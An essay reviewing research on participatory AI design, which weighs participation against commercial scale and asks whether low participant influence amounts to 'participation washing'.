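In *Participation versus scale*, Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) attribute the conflict to three differences between commercial AI and community participation. Companies develop systems centrally, while participatory work is spread across many places. Companies deal with "calculable" publics, which they can define and measure from outside, while communities define themselves. Companies tend to value public input for how it helps the product, while the participatory tradition also values it for its own sake.

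They nevertheless call these tensions "not irresolvable but contingent". They mainly argue that commercial AI needed investment in infrastructure to spread to new settings, and they think participation could spread too if somebody invested in it. The clinic example includes the company's consultations as an extra cost but leaves out the investment in computing, sales staff and technical support that let the company serve 200 clinics.

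Young and colleagues therefore dispute premise 1's claim that growth is nearly costless and treat premise 4 as a budget decision. This is a persuasive reply to the claim that participation necessarily conflicts with scale, but it is less persuasive as a financial case to a company. Investment in sales brings in revenue, while investment in shared control may restrict it, so a firm might reasonably fund sales and not shared control. Meg Young is also an author of the subfloor paper, so the two replies are not independent.

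### The Scandinavian proposal

Elmqvist and colleagues, most of them at Aarhus University in Denmark, want to apply Scandinavian participatory design to AI. They concentrate on systems that people build on top of foundation models. They largely set aside the training of the models themselves, where they think "barriers of capital and scale" would defeat any community-based process.

Elsewhere, Elmqvist and colleagues dispute premise 4, arguing that early participation can prevent expensive mistakes. Workers who check the quality of LEGO bricks rejected augmented-reality glasses, so the designers switched to a display in the table surface. The weather start-up learned in workshops that farmers distrusted its blurry probability maps, and it redesigned them. These changes plausibly saved money, but Elmqvist and colleagues chose cases they already knew to illustrate their framework, and they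 don't measure the savings. The cases also don't quite address the premise, which is about the later stage when the product spreads. Sloane and her co-authors already accept that participation may be worth its cost early on.

A school project comes closer to combining participation with scale. Researchers worked with the teachers at one Danish high school to design tools that students use to label sentences, for example from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, and train a language model on them. They then ran workshops for teachers at other schools, who could adapt the activities to their own classes without repeating the original partnership.

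Elmqvist and colleagues also offer the African-language translation project as proof that participation can scale. The project shows that many people can take part, but it fits premise 3 rather well, because it expanded to new languages by bringing in people who spoke them. It did not spread a finished product without further participation.

The authors look to unions and the law because they do not expect companies to adopt their approach voluntarily. Unions could bargain over the design of AI systems, as Scandinavian unions earlier did over computers. European data protection law already requires organisations to seek the views of affected people when assessing high-risk uses of data, but only "where appropriate". A stricter reading could make repeated consultation a routine part of doing business. The authors list how to reconcile scale with local needs as an open research question.

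### Letting communities train their own versions

Alignment means steering a language model towards particular behaviour or values. Peter and Devlin argue that developers should not do all of it centrally. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) could help, as it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. If *W* is a grid of numbers inside the model, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much thinner grids. A *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers, while thin grids of width 8 together contain 65,536, about 0.4% as many. A community could therefore train and store its own add-on far more cheaply than a whole model.

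Peter and Devlin illustrate this with computer-controlled characters in video games. A community trains an add-on that portrays people like its members and licenses it to game studios. If a storyline is insulting, the community can withdraw the licence. A group that dislikes the portrayal can train its own add-on, so nobody has to produce a single version that satisfies everyone.

This directly contradicts premise 3, because the community keeps its power to refuse wherever the add-on is used. A licence fee would also address the complaint about unpaid work in premise 5. The first clinic, by contrast, gave its advice once and had no way to withdraw it.

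They recommend a different arrangement for their other imagined case, a chatbot that informs voters. Separate models for each party could create echo chambers, so they prefer one national system. Parties, citizens and independent monitors would take part in its design, and a central authority would settle disputes if necessary. The system would avoid the conflict with scale partly because it would serve only one country.

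Both cases are fictional. Peter and Devlin say that researchers still need to test whether communities would find the resulting portrayals acceptable and whether an add-on can overcome biases in the original model. Many communities lack the time, money or technical skill to train an add-on, and it remains unclear who would pay. The owner of the original model would also keep a good deal of power, because an add-on generally works only with the model it was trained for. If the owner withdraws that model, the community's work can become useless.

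## How much influence participants have in practice

Sloane and colleagues did not survey any projects, so their paper cannot show how often participants in machine learning lack influence. They proposed collecting some evidence in a searchable database of design failures, "especially failures of design participation", from every sector. Each entry would link the failure to inequalities such as those of race or class. The database would also record who was absent, including people who had refused to be counted.

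Nobody seems to have built a database of failed consultations, though several collections cover part of the subject. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, which records harmful failures of AI systems much as aviation databases record failures in aviation. But a consultation can fail without causing an incident, for example when a hospital ignores its nurses' advice and the tool works tolerably well anyway. Kim and colleagues built a small database called ParticipAIte, which covers how AI projects recruit participants.

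*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, the closest match to the collection of failures that Sloane and colleagues wanted. The atlas includes a project only if public documents describe a way for affected people or frontline staff to influence decisions, so it leaves out many of those failures. Outsiders can attach critical notes to an entry, so the atlas could eventually record disputed claims as well.

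### What published projects let people decide

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* contains the most detailed count. Fernando Delgado and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and the main AI conferences for papers on designing AI systems with participatory methods. They found 80 and recorded why each project involved people, who those people were, how they took part and what they could influence. They also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. The study appeared in October 2023, so it describes practice up to about then.

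| What the papers reported | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leads chose the participants | 74 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped set the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants could comment on the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Community members stayed involved throughout | 3 |
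| Participants could reject the use of AI | 0 |

Influence over the interface can be useful, since a clear explanation of a system's output may prevent a bad decision. But participants who can change only the interface have no say in what the system predicts or what it is for.

The 80 papers cannot show how often people succeed in stopping a project, so the zero in the last row is less damning than it looks. As Delgado and colleagues point out, all the projects were AI projects by definition. If participants had talked the organisers out of using AI, the project would probably not have produced a paper about designing an AI system, and the search would have missed it.

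The interviews help explain the other numbers. People in companies, universities and government all described limits on time and money, and often they could discuss how to deploy AI with participants, but not whether to deploy it. One researcher admitted starting with people who were easy to contact and leaving out those the system was meant to benefit. The researcher said nobody could vote 100 times a day on where resources should go, so selected participants trained models to decide in their place. This might give them more influence than a workshop would, because it affects every decision, but only if the models reflect their views accurately.

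In *Power and Public Participation in AI*, Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research on AI development. Most of the work they examined informed or consulted participants rather than making them partners or delegating control to them. They also found that the papers often make it hard to tell how much power participants had. This matters for the charge of washing because a reader who sees that a team "worked with the community" may assume a two-year partnership when there was only an afternoon's workshop.

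Participants had a role in formulating the problem in 85 of the 131 projects (65%) in Mushkani's atlas, whereas they helped set the scope in only 10% of the projects that Delgado and colleagues studied. This difference is poor evidence of progress, since the atlas excludes projects without a documented channel of influence and Mushkani deliberately added cases in which people help to govern a system. Even the projects in the atlas rarely included participants in technical work. Only 16 involved them in training a model, and 9 in developing one.

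Kim and colleagues studied who gets invited to participate by examining 37 projects and interviewing five researchers with experience of participatory AI. Researchers usually did the recruiting, most often through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups, and they tended to recruit either the system's users or the people who supplied and labelled its data. Many papers left out details of the recruitment. The 37 projects came partly from the same literature as the 80 and were chosen for variety, so the study can't independently confirm how common low influence is.

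Counting the design decisions that participants influenced doesn't show whether they benefited from the result. Three of the five interviewees said that the non-profits they had worked with no longer used the algorithms they had built, sometimes because the researchers had moved to another university and sometimes because the non-profit had changed how it collected data. A community partner can therefore have real influence over a design and still end up without a working algorithm. One non-profit never adopted an algorithm for daily use but did benefit from the administrative help that came with the research.

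### What happens inside companies

Academic projects produce papers that outsiders can check, but for companies, *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) had to rely on interviews. Between September 2022 and January 2023, the researchers interviewed nine people at commercial AI labs and three outside experts. They concluded that participation in the labs was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect. The method interviewees mentioned most was consulting people outside the company, generally experts in a field rather than members of the public. Because the researchers sought out people with an interest in participation, the labs as a whole may well have been doing less.

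One interviewee at a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described people at a company reassuring themselves with "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." These remarks are closer to direct evidence of participation washing than any of the counts, but they are one employee's recollections and don't show what the company told the public.

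Groves and colleagues also found reasons for companies not to publicize their workshops with participants, and workshops that a company never mentions are not participation washing. Interviewees worried that publishing their methods would give away intellectual property, or that publicity about participation could go badly.

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares the aims of official guidance with what companies do. It draws on 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, a survey of 130 AI practitioners, and interviews with ten of them. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision-making power. Only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar reason, to give agency to the people a system affects, while 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48% wanted to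 make the product easier to use.

Practitioners often left out people they knew their systems would affect. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% involved the public in its development. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who would not use it themselves, but only 11% involved such people. There was no statistically significant evidence that practitioners were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it.

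None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective with its intended users or other affected people. Managers or clients normally set the objective, and three interviewees then used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing. Eight said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared mainly about bad press.

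The percentages are rough. Of the 130 respondents, 99 came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research studies. Prolific had no direct filter for AI practitioners, so the survey relied on other filters and on respondents' descriptions of their jobs. Still, the pattern agrees with the earlier interviews and suggests that much of what companies call stakeholder involvement is ordinary customer research.

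### Asking the public how AI should behave

Some companies have gone beyond customer research and asked members of the public what rules their systems should follow. Cohen and Suzor (2024) describe three examples in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for the "constitution", or set of written principles, that guides its chatbot Claude. Meta, which owns Facebook, piloted citizens' assemblies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched a programme to fund research on democratic processes for governing AI.

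Anthropic's participants had some control over the agenda, because they could add rules as well as vote. At least one of Meta's pilots started from a set topic. Groves and colleagues report that a partner organisation convened assemblies to discuss climate misinformation. OpenAI's effort was less directly connected to its product, because it paid others to study how the public might be consulted. Even if a research team designed an excellent process, OpenAI would still have to decide whether to use it.

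The effect on products is harder to establish. *The urban right to AI* describes the outcome of Anthropic's exercise as revealing tensions between ethical frameworks and trade-offs between values. This outcome concerns participants' opinions and doesn't establish whether any rule they proposed reached a version of Claude that the public uses.

The final decision generally stayed with the company. Cohen and Suzor write that companies still decide which questions to open to the public and whether the resulting recommendations are legitimate or feasible. An article in Tech Policy Press uses Democracy Levels, a framework by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues that measures how much power an authority has transferred to a democratic process. The article places a few early company-led experiments at the lower levels, where the process informs a decision that the company makes alone. Later programmes may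 give participants more power.

The companies' stated reasons imply different standards for success. According to *The urban right to AI*, Anthropic's exercise aimed to align AI with shared values. An advisory vote could achieve that if the company listens and the sample is good enough. OpenAI's aim was more ambitious. In a statement quoted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, OpenAI said that letting people influence the rules of systems like ChatGPT was one way to avoid "undue concentration of power". Advice that a company can ignore does little to reduce the concentration of power, even if the company considers it carefully.

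### Means of objecting that the company does not control

Cohen and Suzor argue that, in addition to better forums, people need ways to challenge decisions from outside. A vote can miss a harm that falls mainly on a minority, because most voters never experience it, and discussion aimed at consensus can hide the fact that somebody gave up or never took part. The prospect of a challenge also gives companies a reason to respond.

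They set out three requirements. People must be able to organise, so they can pool money and expertise instead of complaining one at a time. Power must be divided among bodies that can check one another. Critics also need information from outside the company, such as from independent audits.

The Australian government's "robodebt" scheme was error-prone and unlawful. According to Cohen and Suzor, its failings came to light through complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, class actions, ombudsman and parliamentary inquiries, and finally a Royal Commission. No single channel had to work perfectly, and the department running the scheme could not close them all.

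Bodies that companies set up for themselves have been much more fragile. Most members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company failed to consult them about plans for taser-equipped drones in schools. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after the company changed hands. Even a body with formal power may not be able to make its decisions last. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023, but pressure from staff and investors soon brought him back. Cohen and Suzor partly blame the board, which never gave clear reasons for its decision.

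They recommend protecting internal watchdogs from arbitrary dismissal and creating legal routes for groups as well as individuals to bring challenges. They acknowledge that organising takes time and money, and that companies already listen most to groups that bring in revenue. Outside challenges could therefore favour whoever is best organised. That seems a reason to fund weaker groups rather than rely on forums alone, since a company-run forum has the same problem and the company also chooses the questions.

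Participation washing would also be harder if participants had independent ways to object. If a company announced that the public had shaped its chatbot, participants who disagreed could publicly dispute the claim with evidence, perhaps with support from a union or advocacy group.

### Is a little participation better than none?

Many practitioners know their projects fall short. Three of the 12 people Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended limited participation as better than the alternative. One said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and considered that better than nothing. The same person thought full participation would leave people with no life of their own, because they would have to come to the office and help make every decision. A researcher interviewed by Kim and colleagues regretted leaving out one group entirely and thought even a small, biased sample of it would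 have been an improvement.

The case for brief consultation is convincing when the aim is to find problems. Two hours with five patients may reveal that a form is confusing or a question is insulting, which is useful to learn regardless of how the organisers chose the patients. Many people would also rather give two hours than join a committee for two years.

A weak consultation can be worse than none if somebody uses it to answer critics. Suppose a council wants to use software to decide which tenants to inspect for fraud, and spends two hours collecting comments from five tenants. If it had asked nobody, tenants who objected could point that out. Now the council can reply that tenants were involved, and the objectors have to argue against their own apparent consent.

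The practitioners therefore seem right about information but wrong about consent. Organisers could describe a two-hour feedback session accurately and still keep most of its benefit. Some already find this difficult. Another interviewee, who could do little more than talk "to a bunch of people" without giving them any power, said "we call it 'human-centered design'".

### Why low influence does not prove washing

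The studies are good evidence that participants usually have little influence over the most important decisions. But little influence is only one of the three conditions for participation washing, and the studies provide much less evidence about whether anyone used people's involvement to claim legitimacy.

Delgado and colleagues' search for the 80 papers included terms such as "human-centered" and "value-sensitive", which imply less participation than "participatory" does. A count of who could influence which decisions would not distinguish a team that said it had tested an interface with users from one that called the same test co-design, as the hospital's brochure did.

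Motives are no easier to determine from the surveys. In the study by Kallina and colleagues, only 14% of practitioners said they involved people to increase public trust, which gives little sign that the industry runs workshops for show. But the survey asked people who build AI systems, and someone in marketing may later make a claim about a workshop that engineers ran only to fix a confusing menu.

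To support the charge of participation washing, a critic must also show what the organisers said about the participants' role and what credit they received as a result, such as a regulator's approval, a customer's trust or a grant. Mushkani proposes a minimum record of participation that names the groups involved, the stage at which they took part, the decisions they influenced and how their views affected those decisions. If organisers published this record beside every claim of participation, readers could check the claim.
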